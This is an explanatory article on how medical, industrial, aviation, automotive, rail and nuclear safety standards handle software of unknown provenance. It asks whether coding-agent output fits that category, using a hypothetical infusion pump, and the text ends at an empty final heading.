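# AI-Generated Code as Software of Unknown Provenance in Safety-Critical Systems

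## What is software of unknown provenance?

Software of unknown provenance (SOUP) is software used in a safety-critical product even though the maker did not develop it for that purpose or cannot show how it was developed. Common examples are operating systems, device drivers and mathematical libraries. The term comes from the medical device industry and is formally defined in IEC 62304, a standard for medical device software that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2006 and amended in 2015. Aircraft, car and industrial engineers face the same problem with what they often call pre-existing software.

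Provenance means where a piece of software came from and how it was developed, as far as the records show. Until recently, gaps in those records usually had a human explanation, such as a supplier who kept its files private or a programmer who left without documenting the work. Language models can now write, run and revise code with little human input, and the resulting program may come with no record of how it was developed. This raises the question of whether the procedures for software of unknown provenance (SOUP) suit such code.

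### Process evidence and product evidence

A safety assessor can examine both a finished program and how its developers made it. Product evidence includes test results, analysis of the code and a history of operation. Process evidence includes requirements documents, design descriptions, review notes, test plans and change histories. Regulators want process evidence because tests cover only a small part of what a program can do.

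A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. Engineers also cannot safely assume that a program will work on the inputs between those they have tested. A steel beam that carries one tonne and three tonnes will carry two, but a program that is right for the inputs 1 and 3 may be wrong for 2. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a British study group on nuclear safety, attributes this limit to the discontinuous nature of software logic.

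Their report also quantified what testing can establish. To claim with 99% confidence that a protection system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, engineers must run about 4,600 realistic demands without a single failure. If the true chance of failure were one in 1,000, the probability of *n* successes in a row would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 1% when *n* is about 4,600. Lowering the claimed failure rate to one in 10,000, at the same confidence, would require about ten times as many demands.

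At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, each simulated demand on the computerised protection system took about five minutes. At that pace, 4,600 demands take 16 days of continuous running and 46,000 take 160 days. Testing to support a claim of one failure in a million demands would take about 44 years. The simulator must also produce each kind of demand as often as it occurs in real life, and someone must judge every result correctly.

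Process evidence supplies some of the missing confidence. If engineers wrote down what the program must do, reviewed the design against those requirements, and traced each requirement to a test, an assessor has reason to expect fewer failures on untested inputs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes this view in *General Principles of Software Validation*, which lists planning, verification, testing, traceability and configuration management (control over which version of each part goes into the product) as activities that together support a conclusion that software is validated.

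IEC 62304 relies even more explicitly on records. The consolidated text, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), sets out processes for development, maintenance, risk management, configuration management and problem resolution. The development process covers planning, requirements, architecture, detailed design, coding, several levels of testing, and release. To judge compliance, assessors inspect the required documents and assess the processes behind them. The manufacturer may choose its own methods and document formats, but it must produce the documentation.

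A good process does not prove that a program is good, though. Littlewood and colleagues classed process evidence as generally indirect and advised assessors to prefer direct evidence where they could get it. For example, a reliability measurement from operational testing may be stronger evidence than proof that the tests were comprehensive.

The protection software at Sizewell B prompted a dispute over the two kinds of evidence. The assessors, including the regulator, relied on the quality of the development process, analysis of the finished software and dynamic testing, and agreed that the software met its target of one failure in 1,000 demands. Others thought that statistically representative tests would have justified greater confidence in that figure. Both sides had records to work from, whereas an assessor of SOUP may have to reach a similar judgement with much of the process evidence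 missing.

### The two limbs of the definition

IEC 62304 defines software of unknown provenance as a "software item", meaning any identifiable part of a program, that meets either of two conditions. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, reproduces the definition in full.

The first part of the definition covers software that is "already developed and generally available" and that its developers did not make for incorporation into the medical device. Examples include an operating system such as Linux running inside a patient monitor, and libraries and drivers that the product team did not write. Team Consulting's *Using Software of Unknown Provenance (SOUP) in medical devices* (2019) treats such libraries and drivers as the usual case.

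The second part of the definition covers previously developed software for which "adequate records of the development processes are not available". It applies whether or not the software is generally available, and whatever its original purpose. The manufacturer's own staff may even have written it. *Making Sense of SOUP*, a white paper from LDRA, which sells software testing tools, describes legacy code by in-house "gurus" who knew the application thoroughly and found complete documentation boring. If such a programmer wrote a filter routine years ago and the company now wants to use it in a new heart monitor, the routine would fall under this part of the definition.

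The two parts of the definition identify different weaknesses. Software that meets the first part may have excellent records, which the supplier may share, but its developers did not design it for this device. The first Ariane 5 rocket, for example, failed at launch when software reused from Ariane 4 encountered flight conditions it was not designed for. Software that meets the second part may suit the device perfectly, but nobody can show what its developers specified, reviewed or tested.

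Practitioners do not always distinguish between the two parts of the definition. The Johner Institute's example of SOUP that is not on general sale is software that a manufacturer developed for a different purpose and now wants to reuse. Under the definition, such software is SOUP only if adequate records are missing. Well-documented in-house software that was never generally available meets neither part, whatever its original purpose.

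In the 2015 amendment, IEC added a note that a medical device software system "in itself cannot be claimed to be SOUP", so a manufacturer cannot classify its whole product as SOUP to excuse a lack of records. The Johner Institute suspects that auditors had heard such arguments from their customers. The amendment also created a separate category, legacy software, for complete medical device software that is lawfully on the market but lacks enough evidence that it was developed under the current standard.

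This text is likely to stay in force for some time. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the committee revising IEC 62304 had received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was preparing another. The IEC forecast the second edition for October 2028, but the institute thought 2029 more realistic.

### Where the term came from

The acronym SOUP is older than the medical standard. In 2001 the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, published two research reports on "software of uncertain pedigree", also shortened to SOUP, which it had commissioned from Adelard, a London firm that specialises in safety-related software. It is unclear whether the IEC's drafters took the term from these reports. By 2005 the FDA was using "software of unknown pedigree" for software whose documentation may be hard to obtain, but it dropped the term from the 2023 version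 of its guidance.

HSE wanted to know how engineers could use pre-existing components in industrial safety systems and still comply with IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. According to Adelard, CRR 337 surveyed the evidence that engineers could realistically expect to find about such a component. A second report, CRR 336, covered how to build that evidence into an argument that the whole safety function was sound enough. HSE offered the work as an illustration of a principled approach and did not adopt it as policy.

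In *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, a short summary of CRR 336, Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome applied the term to graphics libraries, compilers, operating system kernels, and complete units such as the programmable controllers that run factory machinery. They thought a mass-market product might be more reliable than anything a single project could write, because thousands of users had already run into its faults and reported them. But they worried that this reliability would be hard to demonstrate, because SOUP usually came as a "black box" with little design documentation. It also often had extra functions that could interfere with a safety task.

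Their case for widespread use has a mathematical form. Suppose a program starts with *N* faults, and each fault causes *d* failures before the developers fix it. After a total usage time *t*, the theory predicts that the mean time to failure (MTTF) is at least

MTTF ≥ (*e* × *t*) / (*N* × *d*)

where *e* is about 2.718. The reasoning is easiest to follow when *d* is 1. A fault that shows itself often is probably gone by time *t*, and a fault that shows itself rarely does little damage. The worst case lies between the two, at a fault that fails about once in a period of length *t*, and it adds at most 1/(*e* × *t*) to the expected failure rate. Ten faults and 1,000 years of combined use therefore give a mean time to failure of at least 272 years.

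The same formula shows that a major upgrade can easily undo this benefit, because it introduces new faults that have had almost no use to expose them. If the upgrade adds five faults and users have run it for a combined total of one year, the bound drops to about six months. Bishop and colleagues concluded that a continuously changing product shows no overall growth in reliability and may even become less reliable.

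Their worked example was DUST-EXPERT, a program that advised factories on handling explosive dusts. It depended on Microsoft Windows, a commercial Prolog system (Prolog is a language for logical rules) and Microsoft's C++ tools. Adelard had no development records for these products. The main evidence for them was their large user base and their suppliers' track record, with fault histories for Prolog and C++. The developers also ran statistical tests of the finished program against a target of one dangerous result per 1,000 consultations. They therefore used more product evidence, some of it from other people's use of the same software, to compensate for the missing process evidence.

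### Coding agents and the records they leave

A coding agent is a language model that plans, writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input. Older assistants worked more like autocomplete, suggesting the next few lines as a programmer typed. *When the Vibes Are Off* (Kemper, 2025) describes agents that design a program's architecture, generate the code, find open-source components, test the result and fix errors.

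The work starts with a prompt, such as a request to add a low-battery warning. The agent's software passes the prompt to the model along with standing instructions and some of the project's files. The model replies with an action, such as opening another file, changing certain lines or running the tests. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. This loop may run for a few minutes or many hours, and it ends in a set of changed lines. A developer, or sometimes another automated step, then accepts the changes into the project's version-control system, the database that holds every past state of the code.

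By default, a version control system keeps the changed lines, the date, the account name and a short message. It does not keep the prompt, the files the model read, the designs it tried and dropped, the tests that failed along the way, or the exact model version. Some tools store a transcript, but it becomes part of the project's records only if someone adds it. Running the same prompt again does not recover the history, because the model may well produce different code.

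Version control never recorded a human programmer's thoughts either, but a programmer at a medical device company normally works from approved requirements, attends design reviews, and can explain a decision to an auditor a year later. A new agent session often starts without the context of the old one, so if asked why the code has a certain branch, it can only infer a reason from the code and any surviving notes. An agent can also write the missing documents afterwards, but Kemper warned that such documentation could look plausible without reflecting reality. The warning was about "vibe coding", in which people accept code without reading or testing it themselves, and it applies less where engineers check the documents against the program.

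People compare AI-generated code to SOUP because the company has a working program but little evidence of how it was developed, much like the firm that inherits a departed guru's code. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) set a precedent for broadening the concept by proposing that manufacturers treat third-party machine-learning models as SOUP when they build them into a device. The proposal covered models that run inside the product, not code that a model writes.

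The formal definition of SOUP may not cover the agent's code, because the company requested the code for this device and can read every line of it, whereas much SOUP is a black box. But the company is worse off than a buyer of ready-made software in one respect. Newly generated code has no other users, so the *t* in the reliability formula starts at zero and there are no fault reports from elsewhere to make up for the missing records.

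An infusion pump is a bedside device that delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. In one hypothetical pump, a coding agent wrote the code that calculates the dose and the code that sounds an alarm when the flow stops or runs too fast. The manufacturer has the source code and a set of passing tests, but no record of how the agent arrived at either.

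## What must a medical device maker do with such software?

IEC 62304 allows manufacturers to use software of unknown provenance (SOUP) without requiring them to recreate its missing records. It imposes smaller duties instead, and how many apply depends on how badly a failure could hurt someone. The FDA may also ask manufacturers that sell in the United States how the component's developers worked.

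### Safety classes

Manufacturers must assign each software system to Class A, B or C. Under clause 4.3, as IEC amended it in 2015, software belongs in Class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if protections outside the software keep the risk acceptable. A hazardous situation is one that exposes people to a possible source of harm, such as an excessive flow of a drug. If the risk remains unacceptable, the software belongs in Class B if the worst possible harm is an injury that is not serious, and in Class C if it is death or serious injury. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. Class C rules apply until the manufacturer has chosen a class.

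In the hypothetical infusion pump, the dose calculation starts in Class C because an overdose of a strong painkiller can stop a patient's breathing. The alarm code only warns people, but it also starts in Class C because clause 7.2.2 classifies a protective function by the risk it controls.

When setting the class, the manufacturer assumes that the software will fail. IEC gives the reason in the standard's guidance annex: engineers have no agreed method for estimating how likely a software failure is. The manufacturer therefore sets that probability to 1 and estimates only the other events on the way to harm:

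probability of harm = *P*₁ × *P*₂

where *P*₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs and *P*₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose the pump has a separate hardware sensor that cuts off an excessive flow but misses one case in 1,000. *P*₁ is then 1 × 0.001. If nurses fail to step in soon enough in one case out of ten, *P*₂ is 0.1, and the probability that a software failure harms the patient is one in 10,000.

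The standard sets no limit for this number, so the manufacturer compares it with the criteria for acceptable risk that it must set under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. If the risk is acceptable, the dose software moves to Class A. Otherwise it stays in Class C, because the possible harm is still death. In the 2006 edition, only hardware protections could lower the class, but since 2015 independent software systems and healthcare procedures have also counted.

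Software is classified by the effect its failure would have, regardless of where it came from. An operating system with 20 years of records and a routine with none belong in the same class if their failures would have the same effect. Each component takes the class of the system that contains it, unless the manufacturer can justify a different class by showing that the component is segregated from the rest.

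Practitioners disagree about whether the assumption of failure extends beyond classification. The Johner Institute argues that it does not, and that manufacturers may use realistic probabilities when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. As a rule of thumb, it suggests that new software fails in no more than one use in 100 if its makers develop it well and test nearly all of the code, and that software with a good record in the field fails at least ten times less often. A manufacturer would need about 460 realistic uses without a failure to claim a failure rate of no more than one in 100 with 99% confidence, by the arithmetic that Littlewood and colleagues applied to nuclear protection systems.

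The guidance annex is stricter and does not allow a manufacturer to count the probability of software failure when estimating the risk of a hazardous situation. The annex is not binding, so both readings remain possible. On the Johner Institute's reading, a component's history could change the estimated risk but not the class.

### The SOUP duties in order

Before adding the component, the manufacturer must plan how to manage the risks of SOUP, whatever the software's class (clause 5.1.7). For Classes B and C, it must also plan how to integrate the component with the rest of the software and test the result (clause 5.1.5).

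Under Clause 5.3.3, which applies to Classes B and C, the manufacturer must then specify the functional and performance requirements necessary for the component's intended use. If a mathematical library offers hundreds of functions and the pump needs four, the manufacturer has to specify only those four, including how accurate and how fast they must be.

Clause 5.3.4, which also applies to Classes B and C, covers what the component itself needs to run, such as a minimum processor speed, amount of memory or supporting program. Clause 5.3.6 says the manufacturer must verify that the device's architecture meets these needs. Together these clauses guard against the kind of mismatch between software and the system around it that destroyed the first Ariane 5.

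The next step is risk analysis. In Classes B and C, clause 7.1.2 lists "failure or unexpected results from SOUP" among the possible causes of a hazardous situation that the manufacturer must consider. The phrase also covers a component that works as its supplier intended but gives results that the engineers using it did not expect. For each cause that could lead to harm, clause 7.2.1 requires a protective measure, which may be in hardware, software, the working environment or the user's instructions.

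If a failure of the component could contribute to a hazardous situation, clause 7.1.3 requires manufacturers of Class B and C software to evaluate the supplier's published list of known faults (the anomaly list) relevant to the version in the device. The manufacturer checks whether each fault could start a chain of events that ends in a hazardous situation. The standard sets this review as a minimum, but it applies only if the supplier publishes a list. If there is no list, the manufacturer must still consider how the component could fail, but with less information.

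Clause 8.1.2 applies to every class of software. It requires the manufacturer to record each component's title, its maker and a unique designator, such as a version number, release date or patch number. Standard libraries count as components, so even a small program can have a long list.

The duties continue after release. In every class, the maintenance plan under clause 6.1 must include procedures for evaluating and carrying out upgrades, bug fixes and patches to SOUP, and for dealing with obsolete components. The clause sets no schedule for checking whether updates are available or components have become obsolete. When a component changes, clause 7.4.1 requires the manufacturer to check whether the change introduces new causes of harm. In Classes B and C, clause 7.4.2 also requires a check that the change does not interfere with existing protections.

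A manufacturer of Class A software can therefore comply without writing requirements for a SOUP component or reading its anomaly list. Even in Class C, the manufacturer judges the component by its fit with the device, its known faults and its behaviour in tests, and none of these clauses requires information about how the supplier developed it. This approach works best for components with many users and a supplier that reports faults promptly.

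### The separate route for legacy software

A manufacturer cannot call a whole product SOUP, but clause 4.4 offers another way to comply if the product is legacy software. IEC added the clause in 2015 to help manufacturers who had to show compliance under European law.

Clause 3.36 requires the product to still be on sale, so a pump that has been on sale since 2004 could qualify, but the new pump could not because it has not gone on sale yet.

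A manufacturer using this route must first assess reports of incidents and near-incidents from users and its own staff, then analyse the risks of continuing to use the software. Next, it compares the documents it has with those required for software requirements, architecture, system testing and risk management. It decides which missing documents to create based on how far producing each one would reduce risk, but it must at least have records of system tests. Finally, it documents the software's version and its reasons for continuing to use it.

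The comparison leaves out detailed design and unit testing. IEC explains in the guidance annex that these activities reduce risk mainly while people are writing or restructuring software. Doing them afterwards in isolation may produce documents without making the software safer. Changing old code to fill a gap can increase risk, because engineers who do not know the code's full history may introduce new faults.

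For legacy software, the annex also allows the manufacturer to replace the assumed failure probability of 1 with an estimate from field data, if the data are good enough to support one. Past performance is weaker evidence if the manufacturer changes the software or puts it to a new use, and the annex calls for reassessing the risks in both cases.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), the main US document, describes what a manufacturer should submit when it seeks permission to sell a device. It applies to off-the-shelf (OTS) software, the FDA's term for generally available components whose life cycle the manufacturer cannot claim to control completely. An undocumented routine by a former employee can be SOUP but is not OTS software, because it was never generally available. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may satisfy the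 law in another way.

The FDA wants a description of each component that answers six questions:

1. What is it? The manufacturer gives the title, maker and version, explains why the software suits the device, and states its expected limits.
2. What computer system does it need? The answer covers the processor, memory, operating system, drivers and patches with which the manufacturer will validate it.
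3. How will users be kept to appropriate actions? The manufacturer explains what users may install or configure, what training they need, and how the device prevents them from running other software.
4. What does it do? This includes its part in handling errors and its links to software outside the device.
5. How do you know it works? The manufacturer supplies tests and results that suit the hazards, with a current list of known faults.
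6. How will you keep track of it? Ideally, the device checks its software at start-up and, if it finds the wrong version, warns the operator and shuts down safely.

The device's documentation level determines how much more the manufacturer should submit. A device needs Enhanced documentation if a flaw in any of its software functions could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. All other devices need Basic documentation. The FDA assesses this risk without counting any protective measures, whereas IEC 62304 lets manufacturers count those outside the software. With a good enough hardware cut-off, the pump's software could therefore be in Class A under IEC 62304 and still need Enhanced documentation in the United States.

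At both levels, the FDA recommends a description, a risk assessment, and test plans and results. The tests should use the exact version that will go into the device. If the manufacturer lets customers run several versions, it should validate the device with each one.

At the Enhanced level, the manufacturer should also provide assurance that the developer's methods were "appropriate and sufficient" for the software's intended use in that device. The manufacturer can do this by reviewing how the developer designed and built the software, including a thorough assessment of the development and qualification records. The manufacturer should also show how it would keep the software working if the developer changed or stopped supporting it. At the Basic level, the manufacturer keeps this information in its design files, and the FDA may ask for more during review.

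This request for assurance goes further than the SOUP clauses of IEC 62304. Because a supplier may not want to share such records with its customers, the FDA lets suppliers send confidential details directly to the agency in a "master file", but this helps only if someone kept the records.

The FDA warns that use of the software "may not be appropriate" for the device if the manufacturer cannot provide the assurance and the risk that remains after protective measures is also unacceptable under the manufacturer's own risk management plan. A manufacturer that cannot see the developer's methods can therefore still make a case if other protections bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.

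Since March 2023, Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has also required a software bill of materials (SBOM) for any "cyber device", which broadly means a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A pump that connects to a hospital network would normally qualify. An SBOM lists the components in a piece of software with their versions, and it must include commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. Listing a component is not evidence that it works. The manufacturer must also give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with security weaknesses after the device goes on sale.

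### A complete entry for the pump's operating system

The pump runs on a real-time operating system, which starts each task by a fixed deadline. The manufacturer bought it from a supplier, so it is both SOUP and OTS software. The table gives a full entry for this component, using an invented product and figures. The entry applies if the software remains in Class C and the device needs Enhanced documentation.

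| Subject | Basis | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Clause 8.1.2; FDA question 1 | ExampleRTOS, from Example Systems, version 5.2.1 |
| Suitability and limits | FDA question 1 | Meets the timing needs below; can run 32 tasks, and the pump has 9 |
| Function and performance | Clause 5.3.3; FDA question 4 | Start the dose task every 10 milliseconds and the alarm task every 50, never more than 1 millisecond late; give both priority over the display |
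| Hardware and software needed | Clause 5.3.4; FDA question 2 | 32-bit processor at 80 MHz or faster, 128 KB of memory, 1-millisecond hardware timer, supplier's driver package 2.4 |
| User actions | FDA question 3 | None; users cannot install or configure software on the pump |
| Effect of failure | Clause 7.1.2 | The alarm task stops, nobody notices a blocked line or excessive flow, and the patient may die |
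| Protection | Clause 7.2.1 | A separate timer circuit stops the motor and sounds a buzzer if the alarm task misses three runs in a row |
| Known faults | Clause 7.1.3; FDA question 5 | Supplier's list of 2 November 2026 has 12 faults; 11 affect functions the pump does not use, and one needs action |
| Tests | Clauses 5.6.3 and 5.7.1; FDA question 5 | All deadlines met in a 72-hour run under full load; timer circuit stopped the motor in all 50 trials |
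| Developer's methods | FDA, Enhanced level | Manufacturer's engineers reviewed the supplier's design, review and test records on site |
| Tracking and maintenance | Clause 6.1; FDA question 6 | Pump checks the version at start-up; a named engineer reads supplier notices weekly; supplier's contract guarantees support until 2033 |

The one relevant fault shows how an engineer reviews an anomaly list. The operating system counts milliseconds in a 32-bit counter, which returns to zero after 2³² milliseconds, or about 49.7 days. In version 5.2.1, a task that goes to sleep just before the counter resets may never wake up. The engineer traces what this could do to a pump that runs for seven weeks without a restart. If the alarm task went to sleep just before the reset and never woke up, and the drug line then became blocked, no alarm would sound.

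The 72-hour test could not have found this fault because it was too short for the counter to reach its limit. The manufacturer knows about the fault because another customer left a machine running for longer and the supplier published the report. The manufacturer could now require a restart every 30 days or install the supplier's corrected version, which would mean reading a new anomaly list and repeating the timing tests. Either way, it should set the counter close to its limit in a test and confirm that the separate timer circuit stops the motor.

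### Watching for new faults after release

An anomaly list can be out of date a day after someone reviews it. Suppose the pump's manufacturer also supplies a web server that hospitals use to send drug limits to their pumps, and the server depends on a widely used open-source component. On Monday an engineer reviews the component's anomaly list and finds no serious faults. On Tuesday the component's developers issue emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers found in an AI-assisted audit. The server now has two known critical flaws, even though its code hasn't changed.

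The manufacturer would first check its component records to see which products contained the affected versions. It would then work out whether an attacker could alter the drug limits, test the fix, release an update, and inform users and regulators where local rules require it. A manufacturer without accurate records would take longer to identify the affected products, while attackers were already studying the flaws.

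Releasing an urgent fix quickly conflicts with testing it thoroughly. The FDA recommends retesting the full system after a change to off-the-shelf software, because the new version may contain unknown code paths that affect other parts of the device. IEC permits a smaller process than full development for urgent problems, but the manufacturer must still verify the change and analyse its risks. Automated system tests can make this work much faster.

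The FDA also suggests checking published literature and searching the internet for other users' experience, in addition to reading the supplier's notices. Neither the FDA's guidance nor clause 6.1 sets an interval for these checks. A manufacturer that checked only once a year could leave a published flaw in its devices for months.

### The second edition of IEC 62304

The 2015 text of IEC 62304 still applies, and its replacement is at an early stage. *IEC 62304 ED2*, a copy of the IEC's project record from Serbia's national standards body (ISS), shows that the IEC approved a working draft for registration as a committee draft on 25 April 2025. It gives 29 May 2026 as a date for the committee draft stage. According to IntuitionLabs, a software company, the German electrical engineering association VDE reported in July 2026 that the next committee draft was due in August, so the committee had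 yet to settle the text.

The committee has struggled with this revision before. According to a note in a later draft, the previous version won approval within the IEC but not at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body (IEC, 2021). The IEC did not publish the later draft as a standard either. Its catalogue gives 2026 as the "stability date" for the current amendment (IEC, 2015). The committee has undertaken to leave the text unchanged until then, when it must confirm, amend, replace or withdraw it. Confirmation looks the most likely choice, because the new edition is forecast for 2028 or later.

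IEC's draft scope extends the standard from medical device software to health software, which includes programs outside medical devices. The draft may also change how the SOUP duties apply. In slides published by Qualio, a member of the drafting team describes two levels of "process rigour" that would replace Classes A, B and C. Software would qualify for the lower level if it was very unlikely to contribute to harm, or if the harm would be negligible. Manufacturers could still count protections outside the software in that assessment. According to the slides, the wording may change.

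Each SOUP clause now names the classes it applies to, so the committee would have to decide which duties belong to each level. The phrase "very unlikely" could matter more, because under the current rule a manufacturer cannot lower the class by arguing that its software rarely fails. If the final text allowed that argument, good development records could help justify the lower level, and a component without them would be at a disadvantage.

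## How do aviation, automotive and industrial rules treat such software?

Manufacturers of industrial equipment, aircraft and cars also reuse software that lacks the records their standards require. IEC 62304 lets a medical device manufacturer use such software without finding out how it was developed. Most other industries expect the manufacturer to reconstruct the missing evidence of how the software was developed or provide other evidence, such as a measured amount of failure-free use.

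### The three routes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 applies to equipment such as a controller that closes a gas valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how much it must reduce the risk. For functions that operate continuously, SIL 1 allows fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours, as Ladkin explained in *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D* (2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Each further level cuts the permitted rate by a factor of ten, so SIL 4 allows fewer than one failure in 100 million hours.

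Part 3 of the standard offers three routes for putting pre-existing software into a safety function. Route 1S, compliant development, applies only if the supplier built the software to IEC 61508 and can produce the plans, requirements, designs, reviews and test results. Buyers often rely on a certificate instead of reading these records. Under CASS (2023), an industry scheme for judging compliance with IEC 61508, assessors should check that the certificate covers the exact version, hardware and build tools in the new project.

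Route 2S, proven in use, replaces the development records with a record of operation. CASS expects the company to show how many copies ran in the field, for how many hours and with what faults. Every part of the software must have been under version control for the whole period. The company then compares its calculated failure rate with the limit for the SIL and states its confidence in the result.

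IEC's technical specification *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) made this route stricter, allowing proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. CASS requires a "similar" pattern of use, but the specification requires identical hardware and an identical pattern of demands. The company must also document that earlier use covered the combinations of inputs, execution order and timing that it claims for the new use, at the same relative frequency. Even then, the software may behave differently because of hidden internal states. IEC has decided to keep this text unchanged until 2027.

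Route 3S, assessment of non-compliant development, is for software that has neither the right records nor enough hours of use. Suppose the gas-valve company wants to reuse a pressure filter that a former employee wrote without documentation. Under the CASS checklist, its engineers would:

1. write a full specification of what the filter must do in the new controller, as rigorous as for new safety software;
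2. describe its design precisely enough to show that it meets the specification;
3. review and test every part of the code;
4. remove or disable functions the controller does not need, or show that they cannot interfere;
5. work out how the filter could fail, for example by repeating an old pressure reading, and add protection against each credible failure.

In *State of the art for "safe Linux"*, a contributor to the same mailing list reduced Route 3S to three questions: what engineers know about the software, what evidence they have that it works, and what happens if it goes wrong. The route requires a specification and a design description, so the company must write the missing documents, but nobody has to recover the former employee's reasoning.

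Whichever route a company chooses, CASS requires a safety manual that states the component's exact version, its known problems, the assumptions behind its safe use and the rules engineers must follow when integrating it. The supplier or the company must have evidence for every claim in the manual. Without evidence to support an assessment, the company cannot use the component in a safety-related system.

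### Rebuilding the records of aircraft software

Aircraft makers normally follow DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. They assign software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives. To show that they have met these objectives, makers use "life-cycle data", which means the plans, requirements, designs, code, reviews, test results and configuration records.

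In DO-178C, "previously developed software" ranges from commercial products to code that a regulator approved for an earlier aircraft. Approved code can generally keep its approval if the maker leaves it unchanged and uses it in the same way at the same software level or a lower one. A maker that alters the code, installs it in a different aircraft, or adopts a new compiler or processor must analyse the effects and repeat any affected checks.

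Section 12.1.4 covers software whose life-cycle data are missing or too weak for the level required. The maker compares the data it has with the objectives and fills the gaps. It may do this by reverse engineering, in which an engineer reads the finished code, writes down its design, derives the requirements that the design appears to meet, and compares these with what the aircraft needs. Other engineers can then write tests from the requirements and, at the higher levels, measure how much of the code the tests exercise.

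The step from code to requirements is the weak point. Suppose a warning should sound when cabin pressure drops to the level found at 10,000 feet, but a programmer typed 14,000. An engineer who works only from the code will write a requirement for a warning at 14,000 feet, and the program will pass a test based on that requirement. Shape of Code's *A safety-critical certification of the Linux kernel* (2025), a blog post, points out that source code specifies what a program does, not what it is supposed to do. Someone will find the error only by comparing the derived requirement with an independent source, such as the aircraft's system requirements.

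Section 12.3.4 allows a maker to use service history as an alternative way to meet some objectives. The maker must show that the software stayed under configuration control, that users reported problems and someone kept the reports, and that the earlier use resembles the new one. It must also analyse every change made during the period, because uncontrolled changes can invalidate the whole history. The section sets no fixed number of hours for credit. The maker proposes which objectives the history should satisfy, and the regulator decides whether to agree.

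Regulators also give credit for a company's established methods. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 20-115D* (2017) lets companies develop new software with processes the agency accepted under the edition before DO-178C. The processes must have no known deficiencies, and the company must already have used them for certified software at the same level or higher. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's matching text, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, calls for an analysis of any changes to the accepted processes and development environment. A company that handed its coding to an agent would have changed both. If it could not meet the conditions, it would have to upgrade its processes to DO-178C.

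### Qualifying existing software for cars

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. Clause 12 of its Part 8 lets a carmaker qualify an existing software component. The carmaker needs a specification of the component and evidence that the component meets it and suits the intended use. Tests must cover normal operation and behaviour when something fails, and must reveal no error that could breach a safety requirement. The qualification holds only while the component stays unchanged.

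Clause 12 also calls for evidence that the component's developers followed a recognised national or international standard. A company without development records cannot supply this evidence, however good its tests are.

Clause 14 lets a carmaker use field data to argue that a component is proven in use. The carmaker must show that the component had the same or a very similar design and use in earlier vehicles, that it stayed under configuration control, and that safety-related incidents were rare enough. LDRA considers this approach more valid for cars than for most safety-critical products, because carmakers produce so many cars.

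In 2024 ISO published a further option, ISO/PAS 8926, for software whose developers did not follow ISO 26262. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (2024) covers commercial and custom software that is already available and "not specifically built-to-order". The carmaker grades the software on two scales. Provenance measures the doubt that comes from how the developers worked, and complexity measures how hard it would be to find their mistakes. The combination determines what the carmaker must do next:

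| Complexity | Developers followed a recognised standard | Gaps in the process, but acceptable ones | Any other process, or an unknown one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not high | Class I | Class I | Class II |
| High, but acceptable | Class II | Class II | Class II |
| Higher than that | Class II | Class II | Not recommended |

Class I software goes through the ordinary qualification in Clause 12. For Class II software, the carmaker must plan extra safety activities. If the design documents are inadequate, its engineers analyse the architecture retrospectively and divide the software into smaller parts that they can examine. ISO allows some adjustments, such as moving complex software to Class I if its developers followed a recognised standard closely enough to make the remaining risk low.

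The carmaker chooses its own complexity measures, such as the number of lines or separate paths through the code, and must justify them. A 200-line filter with no development records could therefore be acceptable after extra checks, while a large, complex program without records might not be. The SOUP clauses in IEC 62304 do not distinguish between simple and complex software in this way.

### Railways and nuclear power

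European railway suppliers now use EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023. *SIL2LinuxMP*, Mc Guire's slides on certifying Linux, says that EN 50128 counted commercial and open-source products as pre-existing software. At every integrity level, the supplier must document what the pre-existing software has to do, what it assumes about its surroundings and how it connects to the rest of the program, and must include it when validating the whole program. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the supplier must also analyse how the software could fail and provide a way to detect those failures and protect the system. These duties are closer to the SOUP clauses of IEC 62304 than to DO-178C.

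In the United States, nuclear operators can use commercial products not built under the nuclear industry's quality rules through a process called commercial-grade dedication. Engineers first identify the product's critical characteristics. For digital equipment, these include dependability, which is partly a result of how the supplier developed the software. Engineers then check these characteristics by testing the product, surveying the supplier's quality controls, inspecting the work as it happens, or studying the product's performance record. Tests alone rarely establish dependability, so operators usually combine several methods. Since 2022, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also accepted certification to IEC 61508 by an accredited body as evidence of dependability.

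### How much failure-free use is enough?

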